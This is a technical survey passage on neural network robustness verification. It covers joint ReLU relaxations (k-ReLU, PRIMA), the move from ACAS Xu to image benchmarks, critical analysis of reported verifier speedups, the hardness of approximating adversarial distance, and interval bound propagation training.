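The triangle relaxation limits every method that treats neurons one at a time. In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) relaxed groups of k neurons jointly, a method they call k-ReLU. They built on DeepPoly, which they say has the same precision as CROWN.

Their example begins with the same two neurons, c = ReLU(x1 + x2) and d = ReLU(x1 − x2). The triangles allow the two incoming values to be anywhere in a square from −2 to 2. But both values depend on x1 and x2, so they can only lie in a diamond inside this square. For instance, they can't both be 2. Taking the diamond into account gives a new constraint:

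2c + 2d − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) ≤ 2, which simplifies to c + d ≤ x1 + 1

The joint constraint limits c + d to its true maximum of 2, whereas the triangles allow 3. In the paper's network, the goal is to prove that c + 2d is at most 4. The triangles give an upper bound of 5, and the joint constraint gives 4.

To find such constraints, k-ReLU first uses DeepPoly to bound sums and differences of the incoming values. It then considers all 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons in the group and computes the smallest convex region that contains them all. The amount of computation grows so quickly with k that Singh and colleagues computed this region directly only for groups of two or three. For groups of five, they combined the constraints from all the smaller groups of three.

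They tested the resulting verifier, kPoly, on the first 1,000 test images for each network. The table shows how many of the correctly classified images each tool proved robust.

| Network | ε | Correctly classified | DeepPoly | kPoly | DeepPoly time | kPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 960 | 160 | 441 | 0.3 s | 307 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 950 | 259 | 506 | 0.9 s | 464 s |
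| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 980 | 158 | 347 | 3 s | 477 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 290 | 243 | 245 | 12 s | 91 s |

kPoly gained almost nothing on the residual network. Wong and colleagues' method had trained this network to be easy to verify, so DeepPoly already proved most of the images robust.

Joint relaxation does not account for all of the improvement on the other networks, because kPoly also uses a linear programming solver and, on the fully connected networks, mixed-integer programming for one layer. A separate test on 100 images gives a fairer measure of its effect. On the small convolutional network, kPoly proved 20 images robust when it relaxed each neuron separately, with an average time of only 9 seconds, and 35 when it relaxed neurons in groups.

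ETH Zurich's SRI Lab maintains a public tool, the *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, which includes DeepZ, DeepPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, and PRIMA, a later method that relaxes neurons jointly. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, PRIMA proved 624 images robust, up from 506 with kPoly.

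## Why did the benchmarks move from aircraft advisories to image classifiers?

In early 2017, the most demanding public test for a verifier was ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft networks with five inputs each. By 2019, most new verifiers were evaluated by how many handwritten digits or small photographs they could prove a classifier robust on. Research on adversarial examples had made robustness the property people wanted to verify, and the data and trained networks were easy to obtain. The change also affected which tools did well, because an image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, but each is allowed to change only slightly.

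### The first exact proofs about digits

Ehlers tried Planet on MNIST in May 2017. The network had a convolutional layer, 48 max-pooling neurons that each pick the largest of 16 values, and 18 ReLUs. It classified 95.05% of the test images correctly. The pooling neurons and ReLUs have 16⁴⁸ × 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰ combinations of states. (Ehlers gives 2¹⁶², which is the result for pooling neurons with eight inputs.)

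| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Can any image score at least 20 points higher as a "2" than as every other digit? | yes | 4 min 25 s |
| At least 30 points? | yes | 32 min 35 s |
| At least 35 points? | none | stopped after 4 hours |
| At least 50 points? | no | 4 min 41 s |
| Can one particular "3" become a "4" if each pixel changes by up to 0.08? | no | 1 min 47 s |
| By up to 0.12? | none | stopped after 4 hours |
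| By any amount, if the changes to neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.05? | no | 9 min 2 s |

The last three tests kept the pixels near the border fixed and considered only one wrong label, while a proof of local robustness would have to rule out all nine.

Four months later, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial example to an image. They started from an example found by an attack and had Reluplex check whether another existed within a smaller distance. They repeated this, narrowing the range each time, until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

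Their network had three layers of 24 ReLUs and an accuracy of 97%. For each of ten images, they searched for the nearest example with each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches. They also measured ℓ1 distance, which requires absolute values. Reluplex can express these as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, but this adds 784 ReLUs to the network's 72. The averages in the table cover only the searches that finished.

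| Training | Distance | Searches finished | Found by attack | Provably nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| on attacks | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| on attacks | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 of the ℓ∞ searches. In these cases, training on attacks raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The defence had therefore made this network harder to fool, on average, by any attack, including those not yet invented. But in 7 of the 35 cases the nearest example moved closer. The result covers only ten images and a tiny network, and Carlini and colleagues do not claim that it holds for larger networks.

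The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness, but says the method is slow and cannot scale to large networks.

### How the test problems grew

The table lists the largest network in each paper. Networks for MNIST take 784 inputs, while those for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, take 3,072.

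| First released | Paper | Data | Largest network | Inputs | ε | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2017 | Katz and colleagues (Reluplex) | ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | 5 | up to 0.1 in the robustness tests | ten rules for advisories, some local robustness |
| May 2017 | Ehlers (Planet) | vehicle collisions, MNIST | 18 ReLUs, 48 pooling neurons | 6 and 784 | up to 0.05 and 0.12 | constant prediction, one wrong label |
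| Sept 2017 | Carlini and colleagues | MNIST | 72 ReLUs | 784 | searched for | nearest adversarial example |
| Nov 2017 | Wong and Kolter | MNIST, SVHN and two others | 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST | up to 3,072 | 0.01 to 0.1 | local robustness |
| Nov 2017, extended later | Tjeng and colleagues (MIPVerify) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 107,496 ReLUs | 784 and 3,072 | 0.1 to 0.4 and 2/255 to 8/255 | local robustness, nearest adversarial example |
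| Apr 2018 | Weng and colleagues (Fast-Lin) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | over 10,000 neurons | 784 and 3,072 | searched for | certified distance |
| Jan 2019 | Singh and colleagues (DeepPoly) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 88,500 neurons | 784 and 3,072 | 0.005 to 0.3 | local robustness, rotation |

In 2018, researchers still tested ReluVal and Neurify on aircraft networks as well as image classifiers. But the aircraft benchmark, ACAS Xu, could not show whether a method worked on larger networks, because all of its networks are the same size.

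### Why researchers chose images

Wong and Kolter describe an "arms race" in which researchers published defences against adversarial examples and others soon found attacks that defeated them. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks had already broken more than half of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Wong and Kolter add that many were broken before peer review had finished. A proof could settle whether a defence worked, at least for a given network, image and ε, which testing against known attacks could not do.

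Researchers studying adversarial examples had also agreed on what to prove. Everyone who presented a defence at that conference claimed it was robust to input changes of limited size, measured by ℓ∞ or a similar distance. A verifier for linear constraints can express an ℓ∞ limit directly, as a range for each pixel.

Images also made it easy to produce many test problems. Someone who knew what an aircraft should do in a given situation had to specify each ACAS Xu property. With MNIST, choosing a single ε gives one property for each of the 10,000 test images, and researchers can compare the percentage verified with the network's ordinary accuracy.

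However, this property covers only part of what can go wrong. Wong and Kolter mention an attack that fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, which change a few pixels a great deal. Tjeng and colleagues say it is still an open question which changes leave an image looking the same to a person.

### How networks passed between groups

Researchers soon began sharing the networks they used for testing. Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on networks provided by Eric Wong, Aditi Raghunathan, Jonathan Uesato, Huan Zhang and Tsui-Wei Weng, who belonged to several competing groups. Tjeng's team could therefore compare exact errors with the bounds that others had published for the same networks. To compare MIPVerify with Reluplex and Fast-Lin, they could use the figures in the Fast-Lin paper instead of rerunning either tool.

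ETH Zurich published a benchmark collection with its analyzer ERAN. It contains 66 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from 110 to about 967,000 neurons, and the first 100 test images of each data set. It also includes the ACAS Xu networks and properties.

Some designs in the collection seem to come from other groups. One MNIST network has the same layers as the four-layer network in the Fast-Lin tests, and another has 48,064 ReLUs, the same number as Wong and colleagues' large convolutional network. ETH Zurich also reports results on Wong's residual network and on two networks from the tests of β-CROWN, a later version of CROWN.

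Because papers used the same networks, readers could follow progress from one paper to the next, for example from kPoly to PRIMA. But 100 images is a small sample, and a lead of one percentage point is about one image.

### What many inputs and a small ε do

For a neuron in the first layer, let c be the value it receives for the original image. If each input can change by up to ε, that value can change by up to

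r = ε · Σ |w_k|

where the w_k are the neuron's weights. The pre-activation bounds are therefore c − r and c + r, and the neuron is unstable only if r is greater than |c|. In that case, the upper side of the triangle relaxation lies above the ReLU by at most

−l·u/(u − l) = (r² − c²)/(2r)

In the running example, take the point (0.5, 0.5). The values entering the two neurons are then 1 and −1, and r is 2ε.

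| ε | Range of a_in | Range of b_in | Largest error at each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 3] | [−3, 1] | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | [0, 2] | [−2, 0] | 0 |

Reducing ε from 1 to 0.5 removes the error because both neurons become stable and the network is linear throughout the region. Even interval arithmetic then gives the exact output range.

Having more inputs, by contrast, widens a neuron's range, because the sum in r runs over all of them. With weights of equal size, a neuron with 784 inputs has a range about 157 times as wide as one with five. Verifiers can handle images because ε is small, and often also because training has made most neurons stable.

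Image classifiers have more inputs, which most hampers methods that halve input ranges, such as ReluVal. Bunel and colleagues found halving highly effective on small problems with few inputs. One of their methods chooses which range to halve by computing a quick bound for each half of every input's range. That takes 10 bounds for the 5 inputs of ACAS Xu and 1,568 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

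They also argue that a large network has far more unstable neurons than inputs, so a search that splits only inputs ignores most of the possible splits. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, however, had 784 inputs and only 121 unstable neurons on average. Splitting on a neuron is still more useful there than halving the range of one pixel, for the same reasons as in Neurify.

Later papers, including *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), reached the same conclusion about large image networks. However, halving inputs works for any activation function, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

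Exact solvers that split on ReLUs, such as MIPVerify, benefit from a small ε because it leaves them fewer neurons to split.

The number of inputs matters little for Fast-Lin and CROWN. It affects the size of the first weight matrix and the length of the final sum, but not the number of cases. Wong and Kolter's original method was more sensitive to the number of inputs because it needed a separate pass for each one, which they considered "completely infeasible" for full-size photographs.

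### Did the new benchmarks favour bound propagation?

For image classifiers with a small ε, a single pass through the network could often prove the property. On ACAS Xu, where many properties cover wide regions, ReluVal and Neurify also had to split the problem into smaller cases. ETH Zurich also runs ERAN as a complete verifier on the ACAS Xu networks, with average times between 1 and 111 seconds per property.

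Researchers also trained many image networks on the kind of bound that the verifier used. Wong and Kolter's bound certified most MNIST images on the network they had trained with it, but none on the ordinarily trained network. Raghunathan's group trained a network to minimize the group's own bound, which then certified 372 images on which MIPVerify ran out of time.

But these conditions also helped exact verification, because a network with few unstable neurons is easy for both kinds of tool to verify. On every network where Tjeng and colleagues could compare MIPVerify with an earlier bound, MIPVerify proved more images robust.

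The image benchmarks showed that bound propagation gave loose bounds on networks without special training. In both the Fast-Lin experiments and those of Tjeng and colleagues, the certified ℓ∞ distances were less than half the true ones, even on small MNIST networks.

Bound propagation had its clearest advantage on larger networks with ordinary training. Weng and colleagues obtained a certified distance within a minute for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, while Reluplex could not finish most of its searches on an ordinary network with 72 neurons. This difference in scale is not explained by small ε values and specially trained networks, which made the bounds look tighter than they usually were.

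### What evaluations use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use both the older aircraft benchmarks and the newer image benchmarks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, tests its method on ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR and photographs of German traffic signs.

The annual competition covers a much wider range. Kaulen and colleagues report 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues list 24 in 2026, with 3,373 problems. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Other networks control machines, predict power flows, detect malware or classify sentences.

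Some of the new problems involve images but have few inputs. In one benchmark, the first part of the network generates a picture of a road from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle ahead. The rest of the network estimates that distance from the picture, and the verifier must show that the estimate is close to the original distance. Ladner and colleagues give the number of inputs for 25 benchmarks, and seven of these have six or fewer, so halving input ranges is practical again for part of the competition.

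The main CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks also leave out easy images, which plain CROWN or a similar method can prove robust. This removes the advantage that a single pass once had. α,β-CROWN still won, though its team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

Two other benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that are hard for ordinary attacks to find. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, using gadgets like those in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof, so every correct answer is known in advance.

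The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems on these networks, including 14% of the problems for one network. The benchmark contains 60 of the problems, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve.

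## How far can the reported speedups be trusted?

Nearly every new verifier from 2017 to 2020 was reported to be many times faster than an older one, usually Reluplex. In most cases, the team that built the new tool also measured the speedup. The new tools were generally faster, but the size of the reported speedup often depended on the computer, the solver or the kind of answer as well as on the method.

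The table lists the main claims. Its last two rows come from *NNV* (2020), which presents a verifier with an exact mode and a faster, approximate one.

| Claim | Times faster | Test networks | Processors | Same kind of answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunel and colleagues: new search methods over earlier verifiers | about 100 | test cases from earlier papers | one team ran every tool | yes |
| Wang and colleagues: ReluVal over Reluplex | 200 on average | ACAS Xu | 8 or 16 cores for ReluVal | yes |
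| Wang and colleagues: Neurify over Reluplex | 5,000 | ACAS Xu | 8 cores for Neurify | yes |
| Weng and colleagues: Fast-Lin over Reluplex | over 10,000 | MNIST, 20 neurons per layer | one thread each | no, lower bound against exact distance |
| Weng and colleagues: Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip over linear programming | 33 to 14,000 | MNIST, 20 to 1,024 neurons per layer | one thread each | yes, both lower bounds |
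| Tjeng and colleagues: MIPVerify over Reluplex | 100 to 1,000 | MNIST, 20 neurons per layer | 8 for MIPVerify, one thread for Reluplex | yes, both exact distances |
| *NNV*: exact mode over Reluplex | 21 and 25 | ACAS Xu, properties 3 and 4 | 4 cores each | yes |
| *NNV*: approximate mode over Reluplex | 547 and 625 | ACAS Xu, properties 3 and 4 | 4 cores each | no, the approximate mode may answer "unknown" |

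Urban and Miné repeat several of these figures in their review and add that DeepGO, a tool based on global optimization, was almost 100 times faster than Reluplex. Reluplex is the slower tool in six of the eight rows above, but its developers described it as a proof of concept.

### Fast-Lin against Reluplex

Weng and colleagues ran both tools on two small MNIST networks and averaged the results over 100 images. They repeated the test with three choices of wrong label: the second most likely, a random one and the least likely. The ratios in the table are calculated from the two tools' running times.

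| Layers | Wrong label | Fast-Lin time | Reluplex time | Ratio | Certified by Fast-Lin | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | second | 3.1 ms | 134 s | 43,000 | 0.0191 | 0.0415 |
| 2 | random | 3.3 ms | 38 s | 12,000 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 |
| 2 | least likely | 3.4 ms | 360 s | 107,000 | 0.0448 | 0.1171 |
| 3 | second | 5.6 ms | 4.7 hours | 3.0 million | 0.0158 | 0.0423 |
| 3 | random | 6.1 ms | 11.6 hours | 6.8 million | 0.0229 | 0.0682 |
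| 3 | least likely | 6.6 ms | 12.6 hours | 6.9 million | 0.0304 | 0.1045 |

"More than 10,000" is cautious, since it matches only the smallest of the six ratios. Adding a third layer roughly doubled Fast-Lin's time but multiplied Reluplex's by at least 126, so no single number can describe the speedup.

The two tools also gave different results. For an image with the average distances in the second row, Reluplex can prove that it is safe at ε = 0.05, while Fast-Lin returns "unknown" after a few milliseconds. The exact distance was 2.2 to 3.4 times the distance Fast-Lin certified, slightly more than the "2-3X" in the paper's abstract.

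The running example shows the same effect. Its output is never positive, so y ≤ 0.25 holds however far the inputs move from the point (0.5, 0.5). Fast-Lin can prove this only up to ε = ⅔, because beyond that its upper bound on y exceeds 0.25. Reluplex can prove it for any ε by splitting.

A fairer comparison would time Reluplex only on verifying the distance that Fast-Lin certified. That distance is well below the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so verifying it would probably be much easier than finding the exact distance.

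In their defence, Weng and colleagues say the table is meant to show how close their bounds come to the true distance. They used tiny networks because Reluplex could not finish on larger ones in reasonable time, and they point out that these networks have 784 inputs, while those in the Reluplex paper had five. Reluplex, however, finds the exact distance, which is worth more than a lower bound, and its developers built it for ACAS Xu.

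The comparison with linear programming is a better test of Fast-Lin's speed, because both methods return lower bounds and ran on equal hardware. Weng and colleagues switched off Fast-Lin's automatic use of several cores. If anything, the software favoured linear programming, since Fast-Lin is written in Python and the linear programs ran on Gurobi. On the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin was 42 to 172 times faster under the ℓ∞ distance across all three choices of wrong label. The headline speedup of 14,000 times comes from a toy network under the ℓ1 distance, where the method it was compared with solved linear programs for every neuron.

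### MIPVerify against Reluplex

MIPVerify and Reluplex both return the exact distance, so comparing them avoids the main problem with the previous comparison. But Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on the small networks from the Fast-Lin paper and took Reluplex's times from that paper rather than running Reluplex themselves.

The two sets of times come from different machines. Weng and colleagues used a single thread of a 2.0 GHz processor, while MIPVerify ran on eight virtual processors at 2.2 GHz. MIPVerify also used the Gurobi solver, while Reluplex used a modified version of GLPK.

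Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the solver matters by running MIPVerify with three of them on a larger MNIST network.

| Solver | Average time per image | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Cbc (open source) | 18.9 s | 0.5% |
| GLPK (open source) | 35.8 s | 3.8% |

The average for GLPK seems to leave out the undecided images. At the paper's usual limit of 20 minutes per image, those images alone would have added about 46 seconds to the average.

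As a rough worst case from these figures, if eight processors made MIPVerify eight times faster and Gurobi made it ten times faster, together they would account for a factor of 80, and a speedup of 100 to 1,000 would shrink to between 1 and 13. This correction is probably too large, because solvers rarely gain the full factor from extra processors, and part of Gurobi's lead may itself come from using several at once. The solver test also does not show how much faster Reluplex would be with a better simplex program. Still, the published comparison does not show how much of the speedup comes from the method and how much from the processors and solver.

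In their defense, Tjeng and colleagues published the solver test themselves, and even with Cbc their bounds on the adversarial error were better than the previous ones. MIPVerify also handled an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, while Weng and colleagues found Reluplex practical only for MNIST networks with fewer than 100 neurons. The larger network was easy to verify for its size, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

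Tjeng and colleagues also used their tests with features removed to predict that MIPVerify would be several orders of magnitude faster than three of the four earlier MILP verifiers and at least ten times faster than the fourth, Fischetti and Jo's. These tests all used the same solver and machine, which makes them cleaner than the comparison with Reluplex. But they leave out the small MILPs that Cheng's group and Fischetti and Jo used to compute their bounds.

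### Cores, time limits and other people's tools

Reported speedups can mislead even when every tool has the same number of cores. Each tool in the NNV test had four, but *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) points out that Reluplex does not run in parallel, so it used only one. If NNV ran four times faster on four cores than on one, its exact mode would be only about five times faster than Reluplex when both used a single core, instead of 21.

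In the same test, one team ran the exact and approximate modes of one program on the same problems, so the difference in speed is a useful estimate of how much longer an exact answer takes. The approximate mode was about 25 times faster.

Time limits can also lower a reported speedup, because an average that includes runs stopped at the limit understates the slower tool's time. On the three-layer network with a random wrong label, Reluplex took 11.6 hours on average, and the speedup was 6.8 million. With a limit of one hour per image, its average could not have exceeded one hour, and the speedup would have been below 600,000.

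Running another team's verifier was also difficult. Shriver (2021) lists the input formats of 13 verifiers, several of which accept only their own format. Reluplex and Neurify had properties written into their code, so anyone who wanted to check a new property had to edit the code. This helps explain why some teams reused published times.

Even teams that ran the same tool could get very different results. Wang and colleagues reported 19,019 seconds for ReluVal on property 3 of ACAS Xu, less than a twofold gain over Reluplex. In the NNV test, run by a rival team, ReluVal took 416 seconds with fewer cores and, going by the published ratios, was nearly 70 times faster than Reluplex. The ReluVal team may have improved the program in the meantime, or the settings may have differed. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* describes two modes of ReluVal and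 reports that the best settings vary from network to network.

### Marabou's evaluation in 2019

Marabou keeps Reluplex's repairs and case splits but removes some of the prototype's handicaps. Its developers had found that translating each problem for GLPK and reading back the results slowed Reluplex down, so they wrote their own simplex solver. They also added ReluVal's symbolic intervals and a divide-and-conquer mode. In this mode, if Marabou finds no answer within a short time, it splits the input region into parts and allows more time for each. Separate cores can work on the parts in parallel.

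The developers tested this mode on 180 ACAS Xu problems, with four cores and a one-hour limit. According to Urban and Miné's summary, Marabou generally did better than Reluplex and Planet. The comparison with Planet also covered Ehlers's 500 collision problems and 81 others. The developers could not run ReluVal on those two sets because of technical difficulties.

Whether ReluVal or Marabou was faster on ACAS Xu depended on the number of cores. ReluVal was usually faster with four cores, but the gap closed as cores were added, and Marabou was faster on average with 64. The Marabou paper itself reports ReluVal's advantage with four cores and attributes it to ReluVal's reasoning about the network as a whole, which Marabou's developers planned to extend in their own tool.

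Another team's test produced less favourable results. Judging by the ratios in *NNV*, Marabou's basic mode was about 1.4 times faster than Reluplex on properties 3 and 4, but its divide-and-conquer mode took about four times as long as Reluplex on property 3 and twice as long on property 4. Both properties are fairly easy, so splitting the input region may have taken more time than it saved.

### A survey that rewrote the methods

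*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* removes differences in programming by rewriting 16 methods in Julia. It tests them in groups whose members can all solve the same problem. Two of its six authors, Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on Reluplex.

The survey's reimplementations favour readability over speed, and some omit features that made the originals fast. Its version of Planet looks for conflicts only after choosing a state for every neuron, while the original checks as it makes those choices. Its version of Reluplex splits as soon as it finds a mismatched ReLU and skips the original's repeated repairs.

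The table shows results for property 10 of ACAS Xu, with three of the five inputs fixed to make the problem easier.

| Method | Time | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's dual network | 0.00043 s | proved |
| Dvijotham and colleagues' dual method | 0.053 s | proved |
| ReluVal | 0.023 s | unknown |
| Reluplex | 2,911 s | proved |
| MIPVerify | over 24 hours | none |
| Fast-Lin | over 24 hours | none |

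Some of these times clearly reflect the implementations rather than the methods. The dual network and Fast-Lin compute their bounds in the same way, as the survey notes, yet their times differ by a factor of at least 200 million. Among the complete methods, the new versions of Planet and Reluplex solved none of 150 MNIST image problems within the limit of 2,500 seconds each.

The survey's comparison of bounds is more reliable, because slow code does not make a bound looser. On an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, Planet's linear programs gave the tightest bounds. The dual network and AI2's zonotopes came next with identical bounds, followed by Neurify, ReluVal and interval arithmetic. Planet took 30 seconds to compute its bounds, while the dual network took about a thousandth of a second.

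The survey also plots each method's running time against the share of true properties it proved. Methods that proved a larger share usually took longer, with a difference of several orders of magnitude between those that proved the least and those that proved the most. A speedup alone therefore doesn't show how many true properties the faster method failed to prove.

### Which speedups survive?

Fast-Lin's speedup over linear programming is the most convincing, because one team measured both methods on the same type of processor and both give the same kind of answer. On the larger networks, Fast-Lin was roughly 40 to 170 times faster, with bounds about 10% lower.

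Its advantage over Reluplex also holds, but is probably smaller than reported. If an exact answer takes about 25 times as long as an approximate one, as in the NNV test, the smallest speedup falls from 12,000 times to about 500. The factor of 25 comes from a different program and different networks, so this is only a rough estimate. But the speedups on the three-layer network are too large for any plausible correction to eliminate.

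ReluVal's and Neurify's largest speedups on single ACAS Xu properties are too big to be explained by extra cores, but their average speedups depend heavily on which properties the test includes. MIPVerify was very probably faster than Reluplex, but its claimed speedup of two to three orders of magnitude is the least certain in the table because the machine and the solver could account for much of it.

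An annual competition with common test problems began in 2020, and Marabou was still taking part in 2024, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Researchers can also test a technique by adding it to a tool and comparing the result with the tool's own latest version. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this with the same technique in Marabou and α,β-CROWN. With the addition, Marabou timed out less often on every benchmark.

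## Why did researchers accept verifiers that sometimes answer "unknown"?

Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly can fail to prove a property that holds, and they often do on ordinarily trained networks. Researchers still used them, arguing that exact answers take too long on large networks, that a count of certified images is informative even if some images remain undecided, and that networks can be trained so that fast bounds seldom fail. Critics responded by measuring how loose the bounds were, and in 2019 one group showed that most of these methods share the same limit on how tight their bounds can be.

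The new bounds also compared well with older ones. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues had proposed a guaranteed distance based on multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change. For their three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues found that this method gave an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.00007. Pixel values in these images go up in steps of about 0.004, so such a guarantee is worthless in practice. Fast-Lin's average was 0.022, over 300 times as large.

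### Approximating the distance is also hard

Even approximate answers can take a long time to compute. Weng and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 distance within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum, unless P = NP (meaning every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm).

Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. Take the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The smallest cover consists of the first and third sets. A small network can express the same problem, with one input per set (1 if chosen, 0 if not) and one hidden neuron per element:

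- v1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − u1)
- v2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − u1 − u2)
- v3 = 1 − ReLU(1 − u2 − u3)
- v4 = 1 − ReLU(1 − u3)
- output = ReLU(v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 − 3)

Each v equals 1 if some chosen set contains its element and 0 otherwise, so the output is positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. The starting input is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0, and any input with a positive output counts as adversarial. The ℓ1 distance from the start is the number of chosen sets. The nearest adversarial input is therefore (1, 0, 1), at distance 2.

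This version fails for fractional inputs. For example, (0.8, 0, 0.8) gives an output of 0.2 at a distance of only 1.6. To handle real inputs, Weng and colleagues first pass each u through ReLU(u − 1 + δ) − ReLU(δ − u), where δ is 1 divided by the number of sets. The result is positive only if u exceeds 1 − δ, so sets with a smaller u no longer count. The network takes the largest of these values for each element, and the smallest of those over all elements, so its output is positive only if the sets that count cover every element. The distance to the nearest adversarial input is then the size of the smallest cover times 1 − δ.

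Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest cover of n elements within a factor of about ln n, unless P = NP. A polynomial-time verifier with a better guarantee would therefore imply that P = NP. A guaranteed lower bound is no easier to find than an upper bound, because multiplying a lower bound by its guaranteed factor gives an upper bound. Here n counts elements, and the network for real inputs has more neurons than elements, so the factor for a network of a given size may be somewhat smaller.

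The theorem gives researchers a reason to settle for bounds, but it also applies to those bounds. Fast-Lin runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP there are networks on which its ℓ1 distance is too small by more than any such factor. Only experiments can show whether it usually does better. The proof does not work for the ℓ∞ distance that most papers used, because under ℓ∞ choosing every set gives no larger a distance than choosing one.

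### What a certified percentage means

If a verifier certifies 80% of the test images and an attack makes the network fail on another 12%, the network is robust on between 80% and 88% of the images, depending on how many of the undecided 8% are robust.

Complete verifiers need the same kind of accounting. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, though users can settle more cases by waiting longer. Waiting does not always help much. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave MIPVerify an hour per image on a normally trained MNIST network with only 200 ReLUs. It left 41% of the test images undecided at ε = 0.05.

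Researchers usually count every undecided image as a failure, so a weak verifier or a short time limit can only make a network look worse. Certified accuracy computed this way is still the main measure in research on certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The measure's one serious weakness is that a low score may result from either a fragile network or a loose bound.

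### Training with interval arithmetic

Training a network on a bound can reduce the ambiguity of an "unknown" answer, because the network learns weights that make the bound tight. Wong and Kolter had shown this with their dual network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that it works even with interval arithmetic, the loosest bound in use.

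Each neuron's range has a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Each training step therefore needs only two extra passes through the network.

Gowal and colleagues changed the bound by merging the last linear layer with the property instead of computing separate ranges for the output scores. DeepPoly took the same step in its two-output example, where it bounded the difference y1 − y2 = g + 1 directly. Because g is never negative, even plain intervals then prove the property.

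The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss that the intervals allow. Training directly on this sum was unstable, so Gowal and colleagues phased the second part in:

1. Start with the ordinary loss alone and ε = 0.
2. Slowly raise ε to its target, which may be larger than the ε used in testing.
3. Meanwhile, shift weight to the worst-case loss until the two parts count equally.

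On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for training on attacks and about two minutes for Wong and colleagues' method. This speed let the researchers train networks with 230,000 hidden neurons, whereas they could not scale Wong and colleagues' method beyond 47,000.

The table compares interval training with two alternatives. Each cell gives the ordinary error followed by the provable error.

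| Data | ε | Interval training | Wong and colleagues' method | ReLU stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% / 2.23% | 1.08% / 3.01% | 1.05% / 4.40% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% / 8.05% | 13.52% / 26.92% | 2.67% / 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% / 49.98% | 36.01% / 49.96% | 38.88% / 54.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% / 67.96% | 71.03% / 79.21% | 59.55% / 79.73% |

Gowal and colleagues trained the networks in the first two columns of results themselves. They verified these networks with MIPVerify's encoding, allowing ten minutes per image and using a linear program if time ran out. The last column repeats figures that Xiao and colleagues published for other networks, so that comparison is rougher. Interval training did best at the larger values of ε. At 2/255 it only tied with Gowal's run of Wong's method, and Wong's own best single network had a lower provable error, 46.11%.

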